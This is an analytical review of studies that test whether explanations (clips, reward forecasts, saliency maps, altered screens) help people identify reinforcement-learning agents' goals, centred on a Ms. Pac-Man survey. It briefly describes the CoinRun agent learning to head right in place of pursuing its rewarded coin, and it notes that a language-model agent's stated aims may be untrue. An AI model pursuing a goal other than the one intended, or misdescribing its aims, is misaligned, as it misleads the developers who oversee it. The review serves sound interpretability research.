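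The two groups did about equally well. They picked the right action to change in 43% and 42% of cases, and found a way to avoid the crash in 17% and 18.5%. But the people who had seen the alternative actions were significantly more confident that they understood the car, which the researchers call "a worrying discovery". In Huber and colleagues' study, by contrast, people learned more from the altered screens but were less satisfied.

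Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*, measured how much it helps viewers to see reward bars, clips of the action not taken, or both. They asked 115 people which kinds of reward each of three simulated cars prioritized. People who saw only selected clips of the car were right 31% of the time. Adding clips of the action not taken raised this to 42%, adding reward bars raised it to 45%, and adding both raised it to 64%. In a second study, 49 people tried all three kinds of explanation and again did best with both together, but 26 of them ranked that combination last.

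The largest improvement was in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained agents to make coffee in a simple Minecraft-like world, then moved, blocked or removed an object, which made the agents fail or take a roundabout route. They showed 70 people a video and four snapshots of the agent's attempt and asked what had changed. Some also saw, beside each snapshot, a generated picture of the scene in which the agent would have acted correctly. People who saw these pictures were right 65% of the time, compared with 27% for the others and about 6% for guessing.

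The task gave the pictures an unusual advantage. The researchers deliberately trained each agent in a world that never changed, and the network that drew the pictures learned from the same world. Its pictures would therefore tend to show the scene as it was before anyone altered it, and participants could find the answer by comparing two images. To test whether participants learned anything about the agent from the pictures, the researchers would have needed a comparison group that saw ordinary snapshots of the original world.

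## Ms. Pac-Man agents with four goals: 100 people try to name the goal

In most of the experiments so far, viewers predicted an agent's next move or said which objects mattered to it. Towers and colleagues asked about the goal itself. In a survey they published in October 2025, 100 people saw explanations of four Ms. Pac-Man agents and chose each agent's goal from a list of four. They were right 53.0% of the time with the best kind of explanation and 22.5% with saliency maps. Guessing at random would be right 25% of the time.

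### Four agents on the same 20 screens

The four goals were eating dots, eating power pills and blue ghosts, surviving, and losing a life. The agents were deep Q-networks, each trained for 10 million steps.

The doctoral thesis *Explaining the Future Context of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents' Decision-Making* (Towers, 2025) gives more detail about the same survey. During training, a game ended as soon as the character lost one life. Ms. Pac-Man always starts the same way, so another agent played the first 100 to 400 timesteps to vary the losing agent's starting points. To lose a life, the losing agent should usually run at the ghosts, but it should keep away from them while they are blue, because the character doesn't lose a life by touching a blue ghost.

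The researchers chose five screens from each agent's play that differed from one another and where the choice of action mattered a lot. They then produced explanations of all four agents for all 20 screens, so people could not identify the goal from the screen alone. But 15 of the 20 screens used for each agent came from other agents' games, and some may have shown situations that agent had rarely encountered.

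Participants were English speakers in North America and the UK, recruited online and paid £5. Each answered four questions about each of the four kinds of explanation, for 400 answers per kind. Nobody told them whether they were right, and they did not improve. They got 31.7% of the first questions right and 30.7% of the last, while their average time per question fell from over 30 seconds to about 15.

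### A clip, a forecast and a sentence

One explanation was a short video of the agent acting in a similar situation. To find it, the researchers compressed the network's internal response to each screen into 16 numbers and searched recorded play for screens with close values. Two screens therefore counted as similar if the network responded to them similarly, even if they looked different to a person.

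Another was a forecast of the agent's rewards. A Q-value of 2 could mean two dots or four timesteps of staying alive at 0.5 each. Towers changed the agents' networks to give a separate estimate for each of the next 40 timesteps, plus one for everything after that. The estimates still add up to the Q-value:

Q(s, a) = E[r₀] + γ E[r₁] + γ² E[r₂] + …

Here E[r₀] is the reward the agent expects from its next action, E[r₁] the reward one timestep later, and so on, with γ as the discount factor. Participants saw a chart of the forecast and a summary by the language model GPT-4o. In one example from the thesis, the summary described positive rewards about every six or seven timesteps.

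In principle, these forecasts could distinguish all four goals. They should show a reward of 1 every two or three timesteps for the dot-eater, and every 20 to 30 for the agent that eats pills and ghosts. They should show 0.5 at every timestep for the survivor, and −0.5 at every timestep for the losing agent while it stays alive.

The simplest explanation was a sentence naming the agent's next action, such as "move left". It served as a baseline because people had to infer the agent's goal from the move.

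### How SARFA makes a saliency map

The saliency maps came from SARFA (Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution), the method that Puri and colleagues had tested on chess players. For each altered screen, it combines two measurements so that the map highlights only what affects the chosen action.

To make the first measurement, it converts the Q-values into shares that add up to 1. The share of the chosen action â is

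P(s, â) = exp Q(s, â) / Σ exp Q(s, a)

and the measurement is how much this share falls on the altered screen s′:

Δp = P(s, â) − P(s′, â)

The second measurement is how much the alteration changes the balance among the other actions. SARFA leaves out the chosen action, converts the remaining Q-values into shares and calculates the Kullback–Leibler divergence D between the shares before and after. D is 0 if they are the same and grows as they move apart. The saliency S is

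K = 1 / (1 + D)

S = 2KΔp / (K + Δp)

This is the harmonic mean of K and Δp, which is low if either of them is low.

Suppose an agent can go left, right or up, with Q-values of 2.0, 1.0 and 1.0. It goes left, which has a 58% share. A power pill is on the left, a ghost is on the right and a cherry is far away. The table shows what might happen when each object is hidden in turn.

| Hidden object | New Q-values (left, right, up) | Δp | K | Saliency |
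|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power pill on the left | 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 | 0.24 | 1.00 | 0.39 |
| Ghost on the right | 2.0, 2.0, 1.0 | 0.15 | 0.90 | 0.26 |
| Distant cherry | 1.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |

The map leaves the cherry dark because the cherry is worth something whichever way the agent goes. This solves a problem with other methods, which marked a chess queen as important although it had no part in the move. But the map shows both the pill and the ghost as bright, although one attracts the agent and the other repels it. One participant had this difficulty and could not tell whether the agent was identifying "places to escape to, or items".

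That may explain why SARFA helped people solve chess puzzles but not identify goals. A chess player already knows that the aim is to win, and needs to find the pieces that matter to the best move. In the Pac-Man survey, people had to identify the aim. Even if a map correctly marked everything that influenced a move to the left, they would still have to work out what goal the move served.

### Which explanations beat guessing

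If people guess, the standard error for 400 answers is √(0.25 × 0.75 / 400), or about 2.2 percentage points, so any accuracy between about 21% and 29% is compatible with guessing. The table gives the overall accuracy for each explanation and the number of correct answers for each goal, out of 97 to 102.

| Explanation | Overall | Eat dots | Eat pills and ghosts | Survive | Lose a life |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
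| Clip from a similar situation | 53.0% | 41 | 69 | 58 | 45 |
| Reward forecast | 34.9% | 31 | 31 | 27 | 51 |
| Next action | 28.7% | 25 | 18 | 46 | 26 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 27 | 21 | 27 | 16 |

Accuracy with the clips is 13 standard errors above guessing, and accuracy with the forecasts is between four and five above. Accuracy with the sentence naming the next action is less than two standard errors above guessing, and with the saliency maps it is about one below, so neither of these last two results clearly differs from guessing.

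This calculation treats the 400 answers as independent, although each person gave four of them. In the most extreme case, each person would have got all four right or all four wrong, and the 400 answers would give only as much information as 100 independent ones. The standard error would then be 4.3 points. The result for the clips would still be more than six standard errors above guessing, and the result for the forecasts just over two.

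The results for individuals show the same gap. With clips, 44 of the 100 people named at least three of the four goals correctly. The number was five with saliency maps, eight with next-action sentences, and nine with forecasts. Guessing would give about five.

Footage of the agent playing worked better than the other explanations, but even with a list of four goals to choose from, people who watched it picked the right one only 53.0% of the time. This is also one of the most direct measures of how well people can tell an agent's goal by watching it. However, each clip was short, and one participant complained that the videos "weren't long enough".

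No group saw ordinary footage alone, so the survey can't show whether matching the clip to the situation on the screen helped, or whether any few seconds of play would have worked as well. Towers and colleagues had invented the clip method and the forecasts themselves, and designed both to explain what an agent would do over time. The saliency map and the sentence explained only the next action, so a test about long-term goals was bound to put them at a disadvantage.

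### Dot-eaters, hunters and losers

When shown clips, people mistook the dot-eater for the agent that eats pills and ghosts 46 times, more often than they identified it correctly. They made the opposite mistake only 14 times. An agent clearing the maze of dots also eats the power pills it comes across, and people may have noticed this more than the dots. They chose "eat pills and ghosts" for 153 of the 400 clips, which partly explains why they did so well when it was the right answer.

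The losing agent was also hard to identify. People thought it was after pills and ghosts 28 times and trying to survive 21 times. The first mistake is understandable because an agent that runs at ghosts could be hunting them. The second could come from clips in which the agent avoided blue ghosts. People also mistook the survival agent for the losing agent 19 times. One participant wondered about an agent's death, "Did it intend to get eaten or did it just make a mistake?" The researchers say their agents sometimes made moves that served their goals poorly, and suggest using stronger agents next time.

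The reward forecasts helped people only with the losing agent, the only one that predicted negative rewards, and about half the answers for that agent were still wrong. For the other three agents, people rarely chose "lose a life", so they were mostly choosing among the other three goals. Of the 275 answers that named one of those three, 89 (32%) were right, compared with 33% for guessing. So people gained nothing from the size and timing of the rewards, although these differed between the goals. Several people found the charts hard to read, and one said they "hadn't got a clue".

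With the next-action sentences, people often defaulted to goals a player would normally have. They chose "survive" 144 times and "eat dots" 111 times, but "lose a life" only 86 times and "eat pills and ghosts" 59 times. The 46 correct answers for the survivor are therefore less impressive, because people also answered "survive" for about a third of the other agents' moves.

Some of these questions could not be answered with certainty. Towers found that agents had the same next action on nine of the 20 screens, and on five of those the agents were the dot-eater and the survivor. In such cases, participants saw the same sentence for different agents. They also noticed sentences in which the agent would move into a wall.

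### Did people misread the saliency maps or just guess?

For every agent, the goal people chose most often based on the saliency maps was wrong. The table shows all their answers, with the correct ones in bold.

| The agent's goal | "Eat dots" | "Eat pills and ghosts" | "Survive" | "Lose a life" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eat dots | **27** | 30 | 22 | 23 |
| Eat pills and ghosts | 25 | **21** | 33 | 20 |
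| Survive | 23 | 33 | **27** | 16 |
| Lose a life | 37 | 22 | 25 | **16** |

Towers and colleagues conclude that people consistently mistook each agent's goal for another. They suggest that people and networks rely on different features, so a person who sees the features a network relies on infers the wrong goal. Their clearest example is the losing agent, which people took for a dot-eater 37 times and recognised only 16 times.

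But guessing could easily produce this pattern. If people choose at random, the most popular answer for any one agent has about a 75% chance of being wrong, and the chance that it is wrong for all four agents is about 32%. A chi-squared test of whether the answers in the table depended on the agent gives a p-value of about 0.2, and the evidence would be even weaker if the test accounted for each person answering four times. The 37 is the most striking number, but people chose "eat dots" for 28% of all the maps, and one of 16 numbers may well be this far from its average by chance.

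So there may be no consistent mistake to explain. The answers are what we would expect if people learned almost nothing about the goal from the maps and chose whatever seemed plausible. The same test on the answers to the next-action sentences also gives a p-value of about 0.2.

### Human gaze and agents' saliency maps

The idea that people and networks find different things important is still worth testing, and an earlier study provides some evidence. In *Machine versus Human Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2020) compared agents' saliency maps with where expert players look. They used eye-tracking recordings from six Atari games, including Ms. Pac-Man. The games advanced slowly enough for players to look carefully before each move. The researchers trained a network on the recordings to predict where a person would look on any screen, then compared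 its predictions with blurred-patch saliency maps of agents playing the same games.

The average correlation between the two was 0.17 for untrained agents and 0.32 for trained ones, where 1 would be a perfect match. The maps of agents trained separately on the same game correlated at 0.92 with one another. Agents therefore became somewhat more like people as they learned, but remained much more like each other. This fits the suggestion by Towers and colleagues, but the comparison exaggerates the difference, because the predictions of human gaze correlated at only 0.56 with real gaze. Even a perfectly human-like agent might not have scored much higher than 0.56.

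Gaze is also an imperfect record of what matters to a person. Guo and colleagues point out that players can keep track of something from memory without looking at it. In Breakout, agents that gave great weight to distant rewards had maps that were bright at the number of lives left, which people rarely look at. Agents that gave less weight to distant rewards had maps that were bright mainly at the ball. The reward was the same, so even a clear difference between two agents' maps need not mean that they were trained to do different things.

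The screens just before an agent lost a life are the most useful for judging the suggestion. In Ms. Pac-Man, the agents' maps resembled human gaze more on these screens than on ordinary ones. In one example, the character and a nearby ghost were important to both the agent and the person, but the agent still ran into the ghost. The researchers describe this as attending to the right objects but making the wrong decision.

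A person who saw that map might reasonably conclude that the agent was trying to avoid the ghost. They would be wrong about what it would do, even though the things they thought important were the ones that affected the network's choice. An agent trained to lose a life should also be sensitive to a nearby ghost, and a saliency map would not show whether it was running towards the ghost by mistake or because it had learned to. Differences between what people think is important and what affects the network's choices may make saliency maps harder to read, but removing those differences would not reveal the agent's goal.

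A more direct test would be to record people's gaze while they played for each of the four goals, including losing. If the suggestion is right, the losing agent's map should look more like the gaze of people trying to eat dots than the gaze of people trying to lose. Guo and colleagues could not test this because their agents all played for the usual rewards.

### Confident answers

After each answer, participants rated their confidence on a five-point scale from "very unconfident" to "very confident". The table groups the two highest ratings together and the two lowest together, and leaves out neutral answers.

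| Explanation | Confident answers, out of 400 | Correct when confident | Correct when unconfident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clip from a similar situation | 271 | 57% | 38% |
| Next action | 220 | 28% | 33% |
| Saliency map | 188 | 24% | 18% |
| Reward forecast | 180 | 37% | 35% |

With saliency maps, people were confident in almost half their answers, but only about 24% of those answers were right, about as many as they would have got by guessing. An even lower share of the "very confident" answers about the next-action sentences were correct, ten out of 48. Confidence was a useful guide to accuracy only with the clips, and even there 43% of the confident answers were wrong. Across all four explanations, 533 of the 859 confident answers were wrong.

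Towers and colleagues call this overconfidence. The scale used words rather than percentages, so "confident" doesn't correspond to an exact accuracy. But if people were confident about an explanation that left them no better off than guessing, their confidence can't have come from what they had learned about the agent. The sentence "move left" is easy to understand, and it is easy to think of a reason for moving left.

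People who were more confident on average were only slightly more accurate (a correlation of 0.159, which accounts for less than 3% of the differences in accuracy). Time spent was more strongly correlated with accuracy (0.325). Most people spent between three and six minutes on the 16 questions, and almost everyone who spent more than eight minutes got over 35% right. Thinking for longer may have helped, or the people who took longer may have been more careful in general. The researchers regret not adding attention checks during the survey to help identify people who were clicking through it.

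Overall ratings of the explanations were just as misleading. When people rated how well each one had helped them understand the agent's goal, the clips averaged 3.56 out of 5 and the next-action sentences 3.50, although people had named the goal correctly nearly twice as often with the clips. The reward forecasts had the lowest average rating, 3.01, but the second-highest accuracy.

Experience with AI or the game did not help. The 39 people who had studied or worked with AI were right 33.0% of the time, compared with 36.2% for the other 61. People who said they understood Ms. Pac-Man well did about the same as those who had played it only once or twice. Knowing the game well might even be a disadvantage when an agent has an unusual goal, but the differences here are too small to show it.

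The researchers also thought that their descriptions of the task and the explanations may have confused people, and that four questions were too few to measure how well each person could use an explanation. Some participants said the pictures were too small. Clearer charts might well have improved the results for the reward forecasts, since the forecasts contained the information people needed. The next-action sentences were sometimes identical for two agents, so clearer instructions could not have helped as much with those.

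### Hunt or eat

An earlier test with only two goals had a more encouraging result. *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* asked people whether a Pac-Man agent was trying to hunt the ghost or eat all the food, with "unclear" as a third option. The study compared two explanations, both made up of pictures of the board.

The first, their own method, groups board positions that the agent is likely to move between, then picks out positions that many of the agent's routes to other groups pass through. Viewers saw several positions from a group, with the one the agent was heading for highlighted in pink. An agent trained to hunt might be moving towards the ghost after eating the pill, or waiting at a distance while the ghost was near the pill. An agent trained to eat might be taking more food and leaving the pill alone.

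The second explanation was based on VIPER, a method that turns an agent's policy into a decision tree. Viewers saw rules for choosing an action, with boards marking where the character, the ghost and the pill could be when each rule applied. The rules showed what the agent would do in many positions, but not where it was going.

The researchers received 37 responses from people with technical backgrounds and removed five that were probably duplicates. Each person saw a worked example of both kinds of explanation, the researchers' own method and the rules, then answered ten questions about each. They identified the goal significantly more often with the researchers' method (p = 0.01) and answered "unclear" less than 5% of the time, compared with more than 25% with the rules.

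Some of the difference in accuracy may come from the "unclear" option. Someone who chose it for a quarter of the questions and guessed the rest would average 37.5% correct, while someone who guessed every time would average 50%. People who found the rules confusing could therefore have scored lower only because they were more willing to admit it. Towers and colleagues offered no such option, so anyone unsure had to name a goal and could express doubt only in the confidence rating.

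The two goals were also easier to tell apart than the four in the later survey. The hunting agent needed the pill before it could eat the ghost, while the eating agent lost reward for taking the pill, so a picture of either agent near the pill could be strong evidence of its goal. In the full game, an agent that eats dots and one that eats pills and ghosts can both take the pills, and a viewer needs more than a glance to see which one detoured to get them.

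*Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) describes a related experiment with a real robot arm whose reward function did not properly specify some feature of the task. Participants gave demonstrations to correct the reward function and did not have to name the robot's goal from a list. In some conditions they had to work out the problem from the robot's behaviour, and in another they received a sentence naming the feature the robot was uncertain about. The researchers kept this sentence always correct to test whether people could use a correct explanation.

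## What the studies count as a correct answer

Before researchers can mark a viewer's answer, they have to decide what the agent was pursuing. They have based this decision on the designers' account of the agent, their own judgement of which objects matter to it, its measured performance, or the reward function used to train it. With any of these standards, researchers can mark an answer wrong when the viewer understands the agent, or right when the viewer doesn't.

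### Rubrics and lists of objects

In the tank game, the rubric for viewers' descriptions was based on four ideas that the designers "wanted the agent to abide by" (Anderson et al., 2020). The trained agent may not have followed them. Six researchers, two of whom had designed the agent, developed the rubric by reading viewers' answers and discussing which ones showed understanding. Two people then separately scored a fifth of the answers and reached 90.2% agreement. This shows that they applied the rubric consistently, but it doesn't show whether the rubric was right about the agent.

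Participants lost points under the rubric for saying that the agent tried to preserve its own health. Yet the researchers thought health might have been the main factor in decision 10, which most people predicted wrongly. They quote a participant who correctly predicted the agent's attack because it would bring enough benefit "but also maintain its HP" (health points). The same belief could help someone predict the agent's move but lower their score if they included it in their description of the agent. The deductions were small, and changing their size had little effect on the comparison between groups, so the problem mainly affects individual scores.

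In the 2021 experiment with clips and saliency maps, the researchers set the points for each object in advance, so they could not adjust them to suit the results. But some of the points were questionable. For the regular agent, participants earned a point for choosing blue ghosts and lost half a point for choosing power pills, although ghosts turn blue only after the agent eats a power pill.

Huber and colleagues scored answers more strictly in their 2023 study of altered screens. Someone who chose both blue ghosts and power pills for the agent that hunted blue ghosts got no point, even though that fairly describes how such an agent has to play. The rule stops people from hedging by naming a second object, but it also penalizes people who named both because they understood how the agent plays.

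### Measured performance

When viewers chose which of two agents should play for them, Huber and colleagues marked the choices by the agents' average results over 50 games. This standard is useful because it depends on what the agents did, not on what anyone intended. It also helps identify comparisons with no clear right answer. Two agents survived for averages of 708 and 696 steps, so the researchers did not mark choices between them.

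But a viewer can identify an agent's goal and still choose the wrong agent. The agent rewarded for staying alive lived far longer than the others but scored the fewest points, so someone who correctly saw that it was avoiding ghosts might have wrongly chosen it to earn points.

### A dot-eater that looks like a survivor

Towers and colleagues treat the reward function as an "objective ground truth" about each agent's goal. One of their Ms. Pac-Man agents earned a reward of 1 for each dot and nothing for staying alive. For example, a single dot might lie between the character and an approaching ghost. Going for the dot would earn the agent 1 before it died. It turns back because it can then expect later dots worth 6 after discounting, even though it earns nothing for a while. In a clip of a few seconds, it might spend most of its time getting away from ghosts.

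A viewer who answers "survive" has described this clip well, since the agent was staying alive. It had learned to do so because a dead agent can't eat dots. But the answer is wrong about what the agent would do at a fork where the dots lie in the riskier direction. If the clip shows no such fork, the viewer can't tell whether the agent is staying alive as a goal in itself or to eat more dots.

People who saw clips in the survey rarely made this mistake. In about 100 answers about the dot-eater, they chose "survive" or "lose a life" no more than 15 times. They more often thought it was after pills and ghosts. Towers and colleagues note that people who saw clips struggled most with goals whose strategies overlapped.

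The survey also doesn't show how well a perfect viewer could have done. The researchers had all four agents, so they could have run the other three on the screens from each clip and compared their moves. If three of the four would have moved in much the same way, even someone who knew how to play for every goal would have had to guess among those three. Naming the goal correctly 53.0% of the time would be a good result if many clips were like that, but a poor one if most clips clearly separated the goals.

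The rewards used to train an agent may not show what it prefers, even when training goes as planned. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* therefore bases the correct answers for its Pac-Man agents on their Q-values and actions instead.

### When the agent has learned something else

Saulières writes that the agent's goal "is to maximize its cumulative reward", and Gyevnar and Towers also equate the agent's goal with maximizing reward. This is a standard way to describe what training is for. But if researchers mark viewers' answers against this definition, they rule out the possibility that an agent has learned a different goal.

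The CoinRun agent was rewarded for reaching a coin, but it kept going to the right when researchers moved the coin. If viewers' answers were graded against the reward function, "it wants the coin" would be correct and "it goes right" would be wrong, even though the second answer better predicts what the agent did in the changed levels.

Gyevnar and Towers are more cautious about sub-goals, meaning what an agent is trying to do over its next few actions. They know of no objective way to determine an agent's "true" sub-goal, and suggest that researchers might have to label scenes by hand. The same difficulty applies to the overall goal whenever an agent might have learned something other than what its reward function describes. Researchers then have to test the agent to find out what it learned.

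This is a serious problem for debugging, one of the main uses these researchers have in mind for explanations. A developer usually knows the reward function already and needs to find out whether the agent is doing something else, but a viewer who noticed this would be marked wrong.

For the Pac-Man agents, the reward function is probably a reasonable guide to what each agent is pursuing. The agent rewarded for surviving lived a long time, which is some evidence that it learned what it was meant to. Researchers could check the others by scoring every agent on every reward function, since the agent rewarded for eating dots should collect more dots than the rest. This would reveal an agent that had learned badly, but not one like the CoinRun agent, which earned its reward in training while heading for the wrong thing. To detect that kind of agent, researchers would also have to change the maze.

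Researchers could also score viewers' answers without deciding what the agent's goal is. They could show viewers a changed version of the game, ask where the agent will go, and then run the agent. A viewer who thinks the CoinRun agent wants the coin and one who thinks it goes right would give different answers, and the agent's behaviour would show which was correct.

### The case for objective measures

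Many researchers avoid the need for a correct answer by asking viewers to rate how well they understood the agent or how satisfied they were with the explanation. Gyevnar and Towers argue that such ratings are not enough because they measure people's opinions of an explanation, not whether it helps them do anything. The ratings may also depend on how researchers word the questions and whom they ask. Gyevnar and Towers add that researchers often adopt rating questions, especially those of Hoffman and colleagues, without a grounding in survey design, and then call an explanation successful without testing it for its intended purpose and audience.

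Gyevnar and Towers want researchers to measure "actionability", which they define as an explanation's ability to affect what people do. For debugging, researchers could ask viewers to predict the agent's next action, identify its goal or sub-goal, or pick the change to a scene that would make it act differently. For people working alongside an agent, researchers could measure how well the team does and how often its members get in each other's way. They also want every study to include a group that gets no explanation, for comparison.

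The argument is convincing within its scope, and the experiments support it. Reward bars, for example, made people more accurate but no more satisfied. But "objective" here means only that the marking doesn't depend on the viewer's opinion, so a question about an agent's goal can be objective and still have the wrong answer marked as correct.

Ratings are also useful, as Gyevnar and Towers acknowledge. They can suggest whether people would be willing to use an explanation, and even an accurate explanation is useless if everyone ignores it. Confidence ratings can also reveal strong but mistaken beliefs, which could leave people worse off than having no explanation. Satisfaction ratings don't require a correct answer, so researchers can use them even when nobody knows what the agent has learned.

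They can also point to fixable problems, such as the visual flaws in the altered screens. A general dislike of AI is unlikely to explain viewers' low satisfaction with those screens, because the group without altered screens had the least positive attitude to AI.

### Do three studies show overconfidence?

Towers and colleagues write that their own survey, the experiments with reward bars, and Huber and colleagues' study of altered screens "converge" on the same findings. In all three, they say, people perform poorly despite high confidence, and their ratings have little or no relation to their accuracy. The survey supports this claim, but the other two studies support it much more weakly.

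In the reward-bar experiments, people's average confidence was above the neutral point of the scale. This doesn't show that they were overconfident, because those with reward bars did fairly well. The bars improved accuracy without changing confidence much, so the results are little evidence that explanations make people overconfident. Towers and colleagues also misdescribe the task as choosing the better of two agents, when in fact participants compared two rewards for a single agent.

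Huber and colleagues measured satisfaction rather than confidence, so their results don't show how sure people were of their answers. A person can be satisfied with a clear explanation and still be unsure of the answer. The people who saw no altered screens were more satisfied than those who saw the older method's screens, although they scored lower. This supports the claim that satisfaction is a poor guide to accuracy.

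Both studies also compared groups' average ratings, which can't show whether the more confident people within a group were also more accurate.

In the 2021 experiment with clips and saliency maps, which is not one of the three, researchers did ask about confidence and checked whether people were more confident when they were right. They reported a slight positive effect for those who saw chosen clips without maps, and otherwise no interesting differences. The evidence for overconfidence therefore comes mainly from one survey of 100 people.

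### Comparing 37%, 50% and 60%

Huber and colleagues compare their altered screens with two other kinds of explanation. They report that people scored 37% of the maximum with saliency maps, 50% with altered screens and 60% with reward bars. The figure for altered screens should be 55%, because the average was 1.65 out of 3. This narrows the gap with reward bars from 10 percentage points to 5.

The three studies scored people differently, which is the larger problem. For each of the two studies that asked about objects, the table shows the score someone would have received by giving the same answer for all three agents.

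| Answer for every agent | Saliency maps, 2021 | Altered screens, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man | 43% | 0% |
| Blue ghosts | 14% | 33% |
| Pac-Man and blue ghosts | 57% | 33% |

Answering "Pac-Man" every time would thus have beaten the average viewer of saliency maps in one study and earned nothing in the other.

The studies also differed in how much people could score by guessing. With saliency maps, guessing would have earned about zero on average, because wrong choices lost points. With altered screens, guessing would have earned between 0% and 20%, depending on how many objects people chose and whether they ruled out Pac-Man. With reward bars, it would have earned 33%.

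A common correction subtracts the score expected from guessing, then divides by the largest possible gain over guessing. For reward bars, this gives (60 − 33) / (100 − 33), or about 40%. For altered screens, it gives between 44% and 55%, which puts them ahead, so the order depends on the scoring. The correction is rough because people rarely guess evenly among the options, so it doesn't prove that altered screens are better.

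A more informative comparison is within each study, between people who saw chosen moments with the explanation and people who saw them without it. Adding saliency maps left the average score at 36%, while adding altered screens raised it from 27% to 55%. This favours the altered screens, although the agents, scoring and format of the material differed between the studies.

### How far the results reach

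Few explanations of reinforcement-learning agents have been tested on people. Towers and colleagues cite a review of 74 papers in the field, only 16 of which included user studies.

The agents in the viewer studies were mostly small and only moderately skilled. In the tank game, each network that estimated rewards had a single hidden layer of 64 units. The simulated cars received 25 numbers describing the road and trained for 2,000 drives of at most 80 steps each. Towers and colleagues trained their Pac-Man agents for 10 million steps and suggest that training for about 200 million might reduce puzzling moves. Stronger agents might be easier to understand because they would make fewer blunders, or harder if they used unfamiliar tactics, as AlphaStar did with its extra workers.

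The games were also simple. The tank had four possible targets, compared with an estimated 10²⁶ possible actions in StarCraft II. Anderson and colleagues warn that their results might not apply to more complex strategy games.

Viewers spent little time with the agents. Half the people in the goal-naming survey finished within about 14 minutes, including the instructions. The tank-game sessions lasted two hours but covered only 14 decisions. Someone who works with an agent for weeks would see many more of its mistakes and have more chances to correct a wrong idea about it.

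*Can you see how I learn?* (2025) showed online participants six videos of a "robot" that was still learning, three for each of two tasks. The study examined what people infer about how an agent learns, rather than what they think a trained agent is pursuing.

Most participants were students or online workers, and few had experience of training agents. In the 2021 experiment with clips and saliency maps, only 14 of the 133 participants said they did AI research. Recruiting such people is reasonable for studying how the public understands agents, but it leaves open whether the explanations help people debug them. Gyevnar and Towers point out that an explanation designed for debugging may help a researcher without helping ordinary users judge how far to trust an agent. A saliency map that online workers can't use may still help the person who trained the agent.

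No viewers in these experiments watched an agent built on a language model. Such an agent can describe its aims in words, which would give viewers another source of evidence, but they would have to judge whether the description was true.
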